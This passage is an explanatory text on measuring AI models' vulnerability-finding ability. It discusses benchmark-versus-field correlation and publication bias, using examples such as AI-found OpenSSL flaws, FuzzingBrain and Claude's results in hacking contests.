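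A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless. If every model solves all 22 bounded tasks, the benchmark can't distinguish between them, even if it worked well for earlier models. Noise in the field measure also weakens the correlation, because a model's result on a few incidents depends heavily on which incidents occurred.

Benchmark and field scores can be strongly correlated without being equal. If every model's field score were half its benchmark score, the correlation would be 1, but the benchmark score would be twice the real performance. A more useful check is to fit a line to the scores of existing models, use it to record a prediction of the next model's field score, and then run the field test. If the predictions are usually within five percentage points, the benchmark is useful for that field task. After several large misses, testers should stop relying on it.

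### Which field results get published

Models are already finding real flaws, which might suggest that all this effort is unnecessary. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a company whose AI system found all twelve new vulnerabilities announced in a January 2026 update of OpenSSL, which is widely used encryption software. The company also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities given 2025 identifiers. This is strong evidence that the system can find flaws that experienced people had missed.

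But 13 of 14 covers only flaws that somebody found and reported, so it isn't the system's recall. To estimate how useful the system would be elsewhere, a reader would also need to know how many other projects it searched without success and how many false reports it produced. The same applies to FuzzingBrain, whose developers ran it on other software after the competition and report 62 discoveries in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of the discoveries.

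Publishing only successes can make a method look much better than it is, even if every published result is true. Suppose 40 teams each scan ten projects, with a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in each project. About 16 teams will find at least one. If only those teams publish, their average success rate will be 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate.

Some developers publish their models' failures. In a report on hacking contests against human teams in 2025, Anthropic says Claude solved no challenges in a qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests. In another contest, with about 180 teams, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. A report covering only the first hour would have been accurate but given a very different impression.

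Selective reporting can also hide successful attacks. Attackers rarely announce them, and researchers may have to wait months for a serious flaw to be fixed before they can describe it. The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating a success rate, since it could overstate or understate it.

A company can avoid much of this problem by publishing its target list and scoring rules before a field test, or by filing them with an outside body if they are confidential. Afterwards it should report every target, including those where the model found nothing, along with the number of invalid reports and the hours people spent checking them.
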